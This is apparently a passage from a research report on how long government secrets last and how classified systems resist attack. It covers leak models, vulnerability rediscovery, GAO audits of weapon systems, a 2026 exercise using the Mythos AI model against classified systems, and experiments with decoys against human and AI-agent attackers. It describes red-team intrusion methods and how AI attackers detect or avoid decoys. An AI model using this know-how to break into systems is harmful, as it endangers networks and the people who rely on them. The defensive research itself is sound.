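Grimes used the lowest rate, four leaks per million person-years, to favor the secret-keepers. At that rate, a secret known to 300 people has about a 0.12% chance of leaking in one year and about a 0.6% chance over five years. If 30,000 people know, the chances are about 11.3% and 43%. At the FBI's rate, the five-year risks for the two groups would be about 30% and 99%. The choice of scandal therefore changes the five-year risk for a group of 300 by a factor of 50.

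The 43% is also mostly a restatement of Grimes's own assumption. He got his lowest rate by assuming that a secret shared by 30,000 people had a 50% chance of lasting six years, and the 43% comes from applying that rate to 30,000 people over five years.

Three days after the paper appeared, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out an error. For groups that shrink as their members die, Grimes had put the current leak rate into a formula that requires a constant one. His curves therefore showed the probability of exposure rising and then falling, as if a secret could become unexposed. In medical terms, the reader wrote, this was like dead patients coming back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed this by adding up the changing rate over time:

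*L* = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*(*s*)) d*s*).

The results for groups of constant size, including those above, did not change. Grimes used the corrected form again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

A smaller problem is that the formula uses the probability of at least one leak in a year as if it were the expected number of leaks, so the yearly rate can never exceed one. If all 3.7 million cleared people knew one secret, four leaks per million person-years would mean about 15 leaks a year, yet the formula gives the secret a 37% chance of surviving the first year. For 30,000 people over five years, the difference is minor: the formula gives a 43% chance of a leak instead of 45%.

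Other critics, commenting on the journal's site, argued that nobody can derive a general leak rate from three cases, one of which has a rate about 60 times that of the others. Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had been open about the uncertainty. Both points are fair, but Bauch's supports publishing the paper rather than relying on its numbers.

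Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) makes two more serious criticisms. Grimes studied only secrets that came out, so his sample excludes the best-kept ones, much as lists of known intrusions exclude undetected ones. Grimes also counted everyone in each institution as knowing the secret. Most of the NSA's 30,000 staff probably did not know about the surveillance programme, and if only 1,000 did, the leak rate per person, *p*, would be 30 times higher. The first problem makes *p* too high and the second makes it too low, and there is no way to tell which error is larger. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these three secrets had not taken part in the conspiracies. Hagen partly defends Grimes on this point, because all three worked inside the institutions and were better placed than outsiders to find out.

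People also differ in their reasons to talk. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's term "defectibility", which describes how what a person would lose by defecting from a conspiracy compares with what they would gain. A technician who thinks a programme is illegal has a reason to expose it that someone maintaining a missile radar does not, so using a single value of *p* for both is a simplification.

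For classified systems, the largest omission in Grimes's model is unannounced espionage. Grimes fitted the model to public exposures, so a secret counts as safe until the public hears about it. By that standard, the Manhattan Project's bomb design was still secret in July 1945, when Soviet scientists already had a description of it. To estimate the chance that an enemy has its AI model weights, an agency would have to add a separate rate for unannounced theft, and there is no good data for that rate.

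The model is still useful for comparisons. When the risk is small, it is roughly *p* × *N* × *t*, so halving the number of people with access halves the risk, whatever *p* is. Grimes thought that secrets probably last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet. *N* can differ between secrets about the same AI system. Thousands of analysts may know that the system exists, while a few dozen administrators can copy its weights.

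### Whether secrets now last less long

Peter Swire, whose model compares how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, later served on the panel that reviewed US surveillance after Snowden's disclosures. Swire (2015) argued in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* that secrets that might once have lasted 25 or 50 years now tend to come out much sooner. He summarised his three reasons in a preview on the legal website Just Security.

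Technology has made leaks easier to publish and secrets easier to reconstruct. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971, needed a newspaper willing to print it, and the New York Times's lawyers at first advised against publishing. WikiLeaks could post files itself. Amateur astronomers share observations that let people track spy satellites from the ground.

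Intelligence agencies once relied on career staff, but they now also depend on contractors, some of whom list the names of classified programmes on LinkedIn when they look for their next job. While working on the review, Swire met no one in the intelligence agencies who would call Snowden a whistleblower, but a leader at a large Silicon Valley company told him that more than 90% of its employees would. Agencies that need the best AI engineers have to recruit from much the same group of people as Silicon Valley companies do.

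During the Cold War, American listening posts collected Soviet signals from a distance, often without alerting the target. Agencies now break into devices, which leaves evidence for defenders to find. Their targets also use the same phones and software as everyone else, so more people have a reason to object, and more companies hold part of the secret.

These reasons are convincing but limited, and Swire did not measure the half-life of secrets. His leading example, the theft of personnel records on 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, involved an unclassified system. Some protections have also improved in response to the leaks he describes, and fewer people hold clearances than in 2013.

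A secret's half-life also depends on the kind of secret. At Grimes's lowest rate, a secret known to 30,000 people has a half-life of about six years, and one known to 300 people has a half-life of nearly 580. The second figure is unrealistic as a forecast, since no organisation stays the same for that long, but the gap suggests that a small, tightly held secret could still last much longer than one shared across a large programme. Swire's argument is strongest for large programmes that use outside companies, and most current plans for AI in government involve such programmes.

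Swire concluded that agencies should apply a "front-page test" before they begin an operation, asking how it would look if newspapers reported it. This advice does not depend on the exact number. For a computer system, the equivalent would be to ask, before approval, what an enemy could do on the day the design leaked.

### How often others find the same flaw

A secret vulnerability can come out without a leak, because somebody else may find it independently. In 2017, two groups published quite different estimates of how often this happens.

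In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied 207 exploits and the flaws they used. The data came from a private research group they code-named BUSBY, which had collected the exploits between 2002 and 2016. The researchers treated the collection as a rough stand-in for a government's. At the end of each year, they counted the flaws that had become public and removed them before the next count. In a typical year, 5.7% of the remaining flaws became public, and in a typical 90-day period, 0.87% did. A flaw and its exploit lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

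Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked instead at public records of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in four widely used programs. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw to its maker. This had happened to 12.7% of the flaws overall:

| Program | Flaws | Rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 1,798 | 10.8% |
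| Firefox (web browser) | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone software) | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 3.5% |

More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

These figures are from a revised edition. In the original, Herr and colleagues put the rates for Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher, partly because Google's automatic testing system had reported the same flaws more than once. They also suggested that rediscovered US government secrets might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. In the revision, they removed that estimate and acknowledged that too little is known about the flaws governments hold to support a strong claim.

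The two studies disagree mainly because they measured different things. RAND measured how often the public finds a flaw that a skilled private group is hiding, while Herr and colleagues measured how often any two people report the same flaw. Bug hunters who compete for rewards tend to use similar tools on the same popular programs, so they often find the same flaws. A group that collects flaws for spying has reason to prefer those that others are likely to miss. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward schemes, fit this explanation, since its hunters rediscovered the most severe flaws less often (16.9% of the time) than the next most severe (28.1%).

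Each result is also uncertain for other reasons. Once a maker publishes a repair, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues probably missed many later rediscoveries. RAND's sample was small, and outsiders cannot check it because the data are private. The Shadow Brokers' release is a third, tiny sample. Herr and colleagues note that others had already found one of its five serious flaws, or 20%, but they warn against reading much into that figure.

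Even the lower rate matters to an agency that keeps many flaws secret. If it holds 20, and each has an independent 5.7% chance of becoming public in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 69%. At Chrome's rate of 10.8%, it is about 90%. Neither study measured how often a rival intelligence service finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret, which is what a defence ministry would most like to know. Ablon's slides call the overlap between such private collections "a big unknown".

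Both sets of numbers are almost certainly out of date because of AI. The data come from a period when people found flaws by hand or with simpler automatic tools. AI models now find flaws in large numbers, which is a good reason to expect more rediscovery. If a rival searches the same program and finds a random 5% of its flaws, it has a 5% chance of finding any particular flaw on the agency's list. If better tools raise that share to 30%, the rediscovery rate rises to 30% too. Rivals who use the same or similar models would probably find the same flaws even more often, because their searches would not be random. Herr and colleagues had already observed this with older tools, and they counted it as rediscovery when two parties found a flaw using the same software.

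The effect could be weaker for the most valuable flaws. An agency with a better model may find flaws that public models miss, and keep them secret until public models can find them too. A very large program may also contain so many flaws that even a fast search finds only a small share. These possibilities make any precise new figure doubtful, but they do little to justify still using 5.7%.

AI tools shorten the time that flaws stay secret in software outsiders can also obtain, because they speed up the search for them. Nobody can work out the layout of a secret network or the weights of an unreleased model from a public copy, so how long those stay secret still depends mostly on how many people have access to them and whether anyone would notice if one of those people made a copy.

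## Official audits and tests of secret systems

The public learns of a breach or leak only if someone discovers and discloses it. Authorised tests avoid part of this problem because the testers choose the network and record its security failures whether or not an enemy has attacked it. They also record the attacks that fail, which foreign spies do not report. If a government published test results for a random sample of its classified networks, outsiders could estimate how easy such networks are to break into.

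Governments usually classify the results of audits and tests of individual secret systems, so the public has to rely on auditors' summaries and occasional remarks by officials. Tests are also better at showing that a system is insecure than that it is secure, because a team that fails to break in may only have been less skilled or less patient than a foreign intelligence service.

### GAO's review of weapon systems

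The most detailed public account is GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). GAO's auditors read reports of tests that military teams ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons in development, including aircraft, ships and communication systems. They also interviewed the testers, the NSA and the offices in charge of nine major weapons programmes. Not every weapon is a classified system, but the comparison is close because the Pentagon typically classifies flaws in weapons already in service as Top Secret or higher. Several programme officials told the auditors that their weapons, which typically had no direct internet connection, were more secure than other systems.

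In nearly every major programme they examined, testers found flaws that could have endangered the mission. A two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several programmes had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default passwords, so the testers looked them up online. One team put up a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue, and another could watch the operators' screens in real time.

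A Pentagon test official objected that these times are a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy can spend months or years on a target, so it hardly matters whether a password takes hours or days to break. The objection is right, but the test results are still worrying because the teams mostly used basic or moderately advanced techniques. On one system, a simple scan, which almost any attacker would try first, caused enough trouble that the testers had to stop for safety reasons.

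The defenders often failed to notice the testers. One team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted one system to imitate an attack, the operators did not suspect anything, because the system often crashed for no clear reason. On another system, the intrusion detection software worked correctly, but its warning was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it.

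Some of the flaws were already known. In one case, the programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same ones to take control again. Officials said they had a solution but had not implemented it, which they blamed on contractor error. Another team exploited ten flaws found in earlier assessments. Secrecy may have hidden these flaws from enemies, but it had not given the owners enough reason to fix them.

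Many programme officials nevertheless believed that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. When the auditors asked for evidence, officials from one agency listed the security controls they had installed but had no test results. The tests had shown that having controls installed does not make a system secure. One system limited what each user was allowed to do, but it sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

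Other officials called the tests unrealistic because the testers had more access and knew more about the design than an enemy would. Test organisations and the NSA rejected this, saying that enemies are not limited by a tester's budget or schedule, and that a head start lets testers imitate a more advanced attacker.

The officials were partly right, because a test that begins with the design documents cannot measure how much longer an attacker would have needed without them. But looking up a default password did not require those documents. An official who dismisses a successful attack because the attackers knew the design is relying on the enemy not to know it, which Kerckhoffs's principle warns against.

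The tests probably missed many flaws. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. A single attacker working full time for a year would have about 2,000 hours, nearly 50 times as long. Testers generally left out counterfeit parts and industrial control systems, the kind of equipment that Stuxnet attacked. In one case, security concerns stopped the team from attacking the weapon through classified networks, a route that a spy with a clearance might have taken.

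Secrecy also made flaws harder to fix. GAO found that classification often kept better defences from reaching the people who needed them, although secrecy suits military systems in Peter Swire's model partly because a chain of command can deliver those defences. Officials who assessed weapons were not allowed to tell other programmes about the specific flaws they found. One programme's staff could not learn about weaknesses in the systems their weapon connected to, and some defenders lacked the clearance to read about threats to their systems. Experts told the auditors that designers sometimes repeated a flawed design because they did not know it had caused problems elsewhere.

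The auditors accepted that there is a good reason for this secrecy, and they did not determine whether the Pentagon had struck the right balance. But their interviews are some of the best evidence that hiding flaws has a downside for defenders, even inside a government.

The review does not provide a break-in rate for classified networks. The auditors chose the nine programme offices to cover different kinds of weapon, not at random, and they withheld the names and numbers needed to check their summary. Programmes could also have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service. The Pentagon's reforms from 2014 onward came too late to have much effect on most of the tests, and the auditors thought it too early to judge the reforms.

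### An audit of missile-defence sites, and later findings

In December 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general published an audit of the classified networks that hold technical information about missile defence. The auditors visited 5 of 104 sites and checked whether staff had put the required protections in place, but did not try to break in.

Auditors found basic security failures at these sites, though not every site had all of them. Administrators had let some users log in with only a password, although the rules required a second proof of identity. Staff had left server racks unlocked and had not encrypted classified files on removable drives, ten years after the agent.btz worm. One site had no system for detecting intruders on its classified network. At another, administrators had still not fixed a vulnerability known since 1990.

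An unlocked rack does not prove that anyone tampered with the server, and five sites are too few to draw conclusions about the other 99. The audit is still more direct evidence than GAO's weapons review, because it covered classified networks in daily use. Those networks had guards, clearances and separate cables, but some of their managers had neglected the protections that matter once somebody gets past all three.

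Later findings are more limited. In 2021 GAO reported that three of the five weapons contracts it reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) covered 24 Pentagon business programmes and found that two had no strategy for reducing cybersecurity threats. Four had not planned their move to "zero trust", which was due by 2027. Under this approach, a network keeps checking its users instead of trusting everyone inside it. Because these are business systems, the figures are some evidence of the department's habits but little evidence about its secret networks.

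The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), conducted more than 50 cyber assessments in fiscal 2018 and found that the department's red teams were still less capable than the most advanced attackers, ExecutiveGov reported. A foreign intelligence service might therefore have broken into a network that withstood one of those teams.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) called for testers to identify cyber vulnerabilities early in development, when they are much cheaper to fix. One entry covers the linked systems that Cyber Command, the headquarters created after agent.btz, uses for its own operations. After several years, DOT&E, the Defense Department's own testing office, still had too little data to judge whether these systems could carry out their mission under cyberattack. It said that the command needed to set a regular schedule of tests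 and invest in the equipment for them, and repeated advice from its two previous annual reports.

In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered cuts that roughly halved the staff of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the effects between January and June 2026 (Defense News, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). It concluded that the cuts limit how deeply and how widely the office can oversee weapons, including those the Pentagon buys through a faster process that skips some of the usual steps (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026).

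None of these later findings gives a current break-in rate. Weapons may well be harder to attack than they were in 2017, because the Pentagon has rewritten many of its rules, but the public has no comparable test results to check this.

### The Mythos exercise

In 2026 US intelligence agencies used Anthropic's AI model Mythos to look for flaws in some of their most sensitive systems. An early version of Mythos also found the attack on HAWK. Anthropic had restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability, and worked with the agencies through Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software.

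The public first heard of the exercise from Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a banking committee hearing on 11 June, Warner said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, as his source.

Twelve days later, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more cautious account, which the trade publication SecurityWeek ran under the headline *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official confirmed that Mythos had found some vulnerabilities within hours, but said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

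In both accounts, Mythos found flaws within hours in systems that the government considered highly secure. The accounts differ less than they first appear to on whether it also exploited those flaws. The official said only that finding them quickly was not the same as exploiting them quickly, not that Mythos had failed to exploit them. Agencies could have confirmed working attacks days later, and a senator summarising a briefing could have described the two steps as one.

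Both sources have weaknesses. Warner receives classified briefings, but he was repeating what someone else had told him. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) notes that he was also arguing that the government should have to evaluate advanced AI models before their release. A dramatic result helped that case. The official may have been closer to the exercise but had an obvious interest in reassuring people, and outsiders cannot check an anonymous account.

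Several facts that would settle what the result means are not public:

- whether the agencies used live systems or replicas;
- whether the model started outside the network or inside it, and with what access;
- whether it had the systems' source code or network plans;
- how many systems the agencies tested, and how they chose them;
- how serious the flaws were, and how much human experts helped.

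The Next Web describes agencies running the model against their own classified environments and does not claim that anyone compromised a real system. By this account, the exercise was not an attack by an outside enemy, but the "environments" could have been working networks or laboratory copies.

The possibilities have very different consequences for an air-gapped network:

| How the test may have worked | What it would imply for an air-gapped network |
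|---|---|
| The model started outside and got into live systems | The separation failed, probably because of a connection that the owners had overlooked or wrongly trusted |
| The model started inside a live network with an ordinary user's access | The air gap may be sound, but an insider, or malware that crosses it, might take over within hours |
| The model examined replicas or source code | The software has flaws, but attackers may be unable to reach or use some of them on the real network |

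The first possibility seems the least likely. A program outside a strictly air-gapped network cannot connect to it, and no report suggests that Mythos crossed from one network to another. Starting inside the network would fit Warner's words better, because red teams often skip gaining entry and test how far an intruder could get. The official's account fits either of the last two possibilities. Agencies may also have tested their systems in different ways.

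Whether Mythos had the source code matters most for the argument about obscurity. If the agencies gave Mythos the code and the network plans, they tested how the systems would hold up after an enemy had learned the design. Kerckhoffs's principle calls for this test, but it does not measure how much secrecy slows an attacker who lacks those documents. If Mythos broke in without them, the secrecy of the design protected the systems for only a few hours, a far worse result for anyone relying on that secrecy.

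"Almost all" is also hard to interpret without a number. If the agencies had picked ten systems at random and Mythos had broken into nine, the share of vulnerable systems could plausibly be as low as 56%. If it had broken into 90 out of 100, the share would probably be at least 82%. If the agencies had instead picked the systems they were most worried about, neither result would be strong evidence about the rest.

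Some security practitioners thought the reaction was overblown. In IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), Jake Williams, who advises the research company's clients, pointed out that an attacker has to get onto a classified network before exploiting anything there. His colleague Adrian Sanabria said Mythos had needed an expert's direction to find serious flaws. That limit may not last, since the researcher who guided the HAWK attack was not an expert in the relevant cryptography.

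Williams's point is sound, but it means that security depends more on the air gap. AI could make a network much less safe even if the network remains just as hard to enter. As an invented example, suppose that something hostile has a 2% chance of crossing the gap in a given year, and then a 20% chance of taking control before anyone stops it. The yearly risk of a takeover is 0.4%. If AI raises the second figure to 90%, the yearly risk rises to 1.8%, more than four times as high.

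Malware on a USB drive would probably not do as well as Mythos did in the exercise. Once inside an isolated network, it could not send questions to a large model on the internet, and the model would be too big to bring along unnoticed. The attackers would have to use AI beforehand to study the commercial software they expected to find. They could not do this for software that only the agency has, but an insider might use an AI model on the classified network to attack that software.

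Attackers may not need Mythos itself. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote in June that Anthropic's Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SecurityWeek. They had a reason to play down how unusual the models were, because they were trying to persuade the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models. Britain's AI Security Institute also judged Mythos substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. But if the experts and executives were even roughly right, an agency's enemies will probably have similar tools soon, if they do not already.

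The larger change from models like Mythos may be in how many systems an agency can test, since human testers had taken over weapon systems in a day long before Mythos existed. In 2018 GAO found that the Pentagon struggled to hire and keep people with these skills, partly because private companies paid much more. A model that does part of the work could let a small team test every classified network regularly, instead of a few of them for a few weeks.

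### What repairs cost: the NSA outage

The agency then has to fix what the testers find, and a repair can stop a network from working. NSANet, the internal network on which NSA staff exchange classified information, went down on 17 November 2026. In *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, Tucker and Toropin (2026) reported that the agency blamed "scheduled routine maintenance" and said its most important capabilities still worked.

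The NSA asked staff to arrive at its Maryland headquarters at staggered times, and by that evening had closed the site to most of them. The next day the network was running again, but managers still limited arrivals because logging in strained it most, a source told Matishak (*NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, 2026). The disruption lasted three days and also affected work at an NSA site in Georgia. On 20 November the agency said it was operating normally (Matishak, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, 2026).

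Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the outage to patches for PHP, a programming language that most of the world's websites use. He said some systems had not come back up as expected after staff patched them. A source confirmed this explanation to Matishak. Senior officials said they had no sign of a cyberattack. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was not satisfied with the official account because other large outages had occurred the same week, and he called for a red team of intelligence professionals to challenge it.

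It is reasonable to guess that AI found the flaw the NSA was patching, but nobody has published evidence that it did. Four weeks earlier, PHP's maintainers had announced two critical vulnerabilities, each with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10 (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). An attacker could use them to take over a web server without a password. The flaws had existed for decades, and researchers found them partly by using an OpenAI model (Sabin, 2026, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*). The NSA (2026) recommended the patches on 21 October. But no official has publicly said that these patches brought down NSANet, and Matishak reported that it was unknown whether a person or an AI had found the flaw.

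Whatever its origin, the episode suggests that the design of a classified network can be partly public. Part of NSANet, one of the most closely guarded networks in the United States, apparently runs on PHP, free software whose code anyone can read. A foreign intelligence service could look for flaws in PHP without a spy at the NSA, though it might not have known which of the agency's systems used the language.

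An air gap gives an agency more time to make such repairs. Greig reported that companies were seeing attempts to attack websites through the new flaws by the day the patches came out, so the owner of a public site had to patch at once or take it offline. Outside attackers cannot send the same request to a server on an isolated network, so its owner can spend a few weeks testing the patch. But the delay is safe only while nobody hostile is inside the network, because an insider could use the published patch to find the flaw.

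Officials from one weapons programme told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but that fully testing one could take months. Old systems are harder to patch. PHP's maintainers no longer fix versions 8.1 and earlier, so an agency still using them would have to move to a newer version, which is riskier than a small patch. Clayton mentioned outdated systems that do not work well with new ones, but did not say whether NSANet had any.

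Warner argued after the outage that AI finds flaws so quickly that agencies and companies feel pressure to patch everything immediately, on systems that were never built for that pace. The risk of an outage does grow with the number of patches. If each urgent patch had a 2% chance of causing a serious outage, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 10% with five patches and about 64% with 50. An agency can make each patch less risky by rehearsing it on a replica of the network and updating a few machines at a time, but both take staff and money.

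Some agencies will probably decide to leave certain systems unpatched. Aaron Turner, another adviser quoted by IANS, recommended further isolating systems whose owners cannot update them as fast as AI may produce exploits. This is a sensible temporary measure, but it leaves the security of those systems almost entirely dependent on keeping intruders out. The agencies have not disclosed how many of the flaws found by Mythos they have repaired.

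## Experiments on concealment and decoys in network defence

Official tests record whether a team broke in, but rarely how much longer it would have needed if it had known less. Researchers can measure this by hiding something from only some of the attackers. The best such evidence concerns decoys, which are fake computers, files or passwords that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. The owner keeps secret which ones are fake, so an attacker has to try them to find out.

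### The Tularosa study

In the largest experiment on the subject, *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019), more than 130 professional red-team members spent two days attacking a simulated company network. Each had a separate copy with 50 real machines, half running Windows and half Linux. Some copies also had 50 decoys that answered scans almost exactly as real machines would but that nobody could break into. The attackers began with a foothold inside the network and had to learn as much as possible about valuable targets without spoiling later operations.

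The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether the instructions warned of possible deception. Of the four resulting groups, one received a false warning and another faced decoys without a warning. The conditions changed on the second day, and the main results come from the first.

The researchers recorded keystrokes, screens and network traffic, and the decoys logged every contact. Participants reported their finds in a chat program as they worked and wrote a summary at the end of the day. They also filled in questionnaires about how confused, confident, surprised or frustrated they felt.

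*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed results for 123 of its 139 participants. Among other things, it measured the use of EternalBlue, the exploit that the Shadow Brokers published in 2017, because several of the real machines were vulnerable to it.

| Group | People | Successful exploits reported (average) | EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines (average) | People who stole valuable files |
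|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 2 |

Decoys clearly hindered attackers. Those who faced them reported far fewer successes and typed commands aimed at about 23 real machines on average, compared with 32 for the others. Fewer of them stole valuable files, although that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues report an average of 1.4 successes for the two decoy groups combined, which is inconsistent with the groups' separate averages of 2.3 and 1.9. They also left out comparisons that found no significant difference, so decoys probably look more consistently effective in the paper than they were.

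The most useful result for a defender is that every attacker who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. When attackers had not been warned about decoys, the first alert came after about 21 minutes on average. However, a single packet sent to a decoy was enough to trigger an alert, so a routine scan of the whole network would have set one off. Nobody was watching for alerts during the exercise, so the study can't show how often a defender would have stopped the attack in time.

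Half the machines were decoys, and 52% of the commands that named a particular machine named a decoy, which is roughly what one would expect from people who could not tell the difference. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and the same person also mistook several real machines for decoys. This participant wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot" (a decoy).

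In *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), attackers reported more confusion when decoys were present. Those who believed there was deception were also more likely to express self-doubt and become frustrated. People who faced decoys without a warning were more likely than the control group to call the network secure at the end of the day, even though it had the same 50 real machines with the same flaws. This helps a defender if it makes spies give up, but an agency that tests a network full of decoys could get a reassuring report from its own red team while the flaws remain.

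### What changed when attackers expected deception

Decoys can still work when attackers know about them. In the Tularosa study, attackers who faced decoys and had been warned made the least progress on several measures. They aimed a common attack tool at an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for the unwarned group. They also set off their first alert after about 12 minutes instead of 21, apparently because some of them went looking for the deception.

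Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys combined with a warning had the greatest effect, but some of their evidence is ambiguous. Only 11 of the warned attackers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned. The researchers treat this as a sign that the warning slowed people down, though it may also have helped some avoid decoys. It is safer to conclude that a vague warning did not make the decoys ineffective. A later dissertation, *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, supports the stronger claim, but it reanalysed network traffic from the same study, so it is not independent evidence.

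Without decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect. Some participants blamed deception that did not exist, and one reported spending most of the day "going down rabbit holes that led me nowhere". Still, the study offers little support for hinting at secret defences without installing any.

*The Moonraker Study* (2020) provides some independent support for the effect of unannounced deception. In the experiment, the machines themselves returned false answers to certain commands. This stopped participants from completing a data theft and left them more confused and surprised.

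### AI agents as attackers

An AI agent may not become discouraged as a person does, so results from experiments on people might not apply to it. Experiments so far suggest that decoys can still divert and expose AI agents, but their effectiveness depends heavily on where the defender puts them.

In an early test in *Perry* (2025), Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data from a test network in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of 30 runs with them. About 90% of its commands went to decoys. Two successes are too few to establish much, and current models are far more capable.

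*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger attackers against single web applications. Before each attack, an AI model read the application's code and planned decoys to suit it. A program in front of the application then watched for visitors who touched a decoy or attacked a part the model had marked as risky, and moved them to an isolated copy containing fake secrets. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 real applications without this defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, broke into 20 without it and none with it, although only 31 of the 40 defended runs were valid. On 20 applications that the researchers had not used to design the defence, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 to none.

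For 14 of the original 40 applications and 12 of the new 20, ARTEX's attacks worked on the copy instead of the real one. The defence typically identified ARTEX within half a minute, after five or six requests, and its success depended on this early detection. Roh and colleagues did not test blocking the same visitors alone, so it is unclear how much the decoys and the copy added. Each attacker kept a single identity throughout, whereas a real attacker might return as a new visitor.

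Every attacker, including those facing no defence, was told to distrust anything that looked conveniently placed. The decoys therefore worked on AI agents that had been warned, as they had on warned humans. But without an unwarned group for comparison, it is unclear whether the warning helped or weakened the defence.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, separated the effect of decoys from that of ordinary repairs. A small AI model stole the protected records in all 20 sessions when the test system leaked a real access key. It failed in all 20 after Ghifiardi closed the leak, and in all 20 when Ghifiardi also put a fake key in the real one's place. The repair alone had stopped every theft, so the fake key could not prevent any more, but it did expose the attacker, and the system cut off the attacker's access in 19 of the 20 sessions. In an earlier trial, another small model ignored every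 decoy placed beside a real leak and took the real key. The models were weak and there was only one mock target, but the results are a good reason not to leave a known flaw open and rely on decoys around it.

In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key used the fake one instead and lost its access, a problem that the Tularosa study could not have revealed. Decoy alerts are valuable because honest users have no reason to set them off. An agency that lets AI agents work on its network can rely less on this assumption, and may prefer a response to alerts that it can easily reverse.

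Knowledge more specific than the Tularosa warning can weaken the defence far more. In *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), AI attackers identified 97% of decoys when they knew the telltale signs of common decoy products, and 19% when they did not.

### Delay, detection and secrets that can change

Decoys make an attacker search more places, and they make wrong choices visible to defenders. In a network like the one in the Tularosa study, with 50 real machines and 50 decoys, an attacker who cannot tell them apart needs about twice as many attempts to find one particular machine by trial as they would without decoys. The attacker also has only about a 3% chance of trying five machines without touching a decoy. An attacker who could recognise and avoid 97% of the decoys would have about an 86% chance.

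In *Perry*'s experiments with scripted attackers, decoys that did nothing after an attacker touched them delayed attacks but rarely stopped them. The defence stopped many more attacks when it responded automatically, for example by restoring any machine that had contacted a decoy to a clean state. Delays also give defenders less time against an AI agent that can work through a network in minutes, so automatic responses probably matter more than they did against human attackers.

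If the list of decoy machines leaks, the owner can move the decoys, much as the householder in Swire's model can dig new pits. The list resembles a key in that the owner can change it, but it is much weaker because an attacker can test one machine at a time instead of having to guess the whole list. The protection comes from the alarm that a wrong guess sets off.

The way a decoy product works is closer to a fixed design, so moving it to another part of the network does not help once attackers know its telltale signs. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that decoys planted in advance influenced, on average, fewer than one in five of the steps that recent AI agents took. They then built a system that creates new decoys in response to what the attacker does. It absorbed about half of the agents' actions, and no real application was compromised in any of the 60 attacker-application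 pairings, even with three attempts each. The share of steps influenced and the share of actions absorbed are different measures, so comparing them does not show exactly how much the changes helped.

Keeping a classified network's layout secret provides only part of this protection. Spafford pointed out that it forces intruders to probe, but the layout may stay the same for years, and an intruder who reaches the wrong real machine does not automatically trigger an alarm.

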